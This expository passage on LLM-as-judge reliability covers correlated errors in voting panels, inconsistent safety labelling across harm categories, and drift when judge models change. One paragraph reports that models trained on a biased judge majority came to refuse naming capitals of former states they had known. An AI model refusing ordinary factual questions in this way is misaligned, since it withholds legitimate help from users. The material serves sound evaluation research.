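Voting improves on a single verdict only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. In their judge-reliability audit, Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from the same model, with enough randomness for the votes to differ. On the LLMBar pairs, the errors correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and at 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. By the earlier formula for effective panel size, five votes were equivalent to 1.0 to 1.4 independent votes.

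Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. This is a poor test of voting, because a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse as independent votes are added, and five independent votes would have been right about 43 percent of the time. The panels taken together provide stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the panels' accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, while predictions that used the measured correlation missed by 0.8.

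Averaging scores has the same limit. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging five judges reduces the variance of the error by 24 percent, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by only 30 percent. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every judge shares.

Yang and colleagues found that panels mixing models from different companies also fell short of what independent votes would have achieved. In their study of Indian languages, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated how much averaging several judges could improve agreement with the average of two human raters. For linguistic acceptability, their figures are equivalent to correlations of about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five and a projected 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges. A third human rater reached 0.43. For task quality, which had verifiable requirements, two judges were already slightly better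 than the third rater.

A majority vote during training may also fail to remove a bias that the judges share. Yue and Vance used the majority verdict of five judges, and the panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers naming capitals of former states. The two trained models then refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the capitals in that category that they had known.

### Disagreement about what is safe

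Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards, especially for words such as "safe". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on responses written by GPT-4o-mini. Some responses were to requests about automated decisions about people or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and others were to requests about violence, crime and self-harm. The judges answered yes/no questions about each response in English and five other languages.

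| Question | Agreement on advice and decisions (alpha) | Agreement on violence and other overt harms (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.65 |

A Krippendorff's alpha of 0 means that judges agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was near zero for the safety of advice, even though any two judges gave the same answer 74 to 79 percent of the time. If two judges each called 85 percent of responses safe at random, they would agree in 74.5 percent of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that judges are reliable when nearly all the answers are the same.

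Differences in severity explain some of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly called it safe. Adjusting the thresholds would make the judges call similar numbers of responses unsafe, but they might still choose different ones. This can't be settled from the study, because the judges gave only yes/no answers and there were no human labels to show which standard was right.

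Individual judges were not always consistent either. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi version of one response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe although it lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges agreed more about explicit features, such as whether a response refused a violent request. A developer could therefore replace "Is this safe?" with questions about observable features and decide separately which combinations of features are acceptable. Agreement about warnings was low, so even these questions need precisely defined terms.

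### When the judge changes

Survey researchers expect a respondent's habits to change slowly, but a company can replace the model behind a judge overnight. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that closed models may change without notice. Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of the model, the chat template, the rubric, the settings for generating text, the program that reads the verdict and the system that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new judge, whose biases the developer has to measure again.

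Accuracy alone may not reveal the change. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of a model and found a significant difference in accuracy in only two. Severity can still shift between versions, as it did in the essay audit, and two monitors with the same d′ can have very different thresholds.

As in the essay audit, re-scoring a fixed set of cases can detect this. In the monitoring example, a set of 1,000 good cases would produce about 20 flags at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and about 50 at 5 percent. Chance would usually move the count of 20 by only 4 or 5, so a rise to 50 would be obvious. The fall in missed cases would be much harder to see. Out of 100 known bad cases, the monitor would catch about 95 instead of 90, and chance could easily produce that difference.

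For training, the developer should use one version of the judge for all the answers to a prompt, so that its severity still cancels out. But the new version may reward different content or forms. The developer can check for changed preferences before the model starts to learn them by testing the judge on pairs of equally good answers that differ in one feature, such as length or self-praise.
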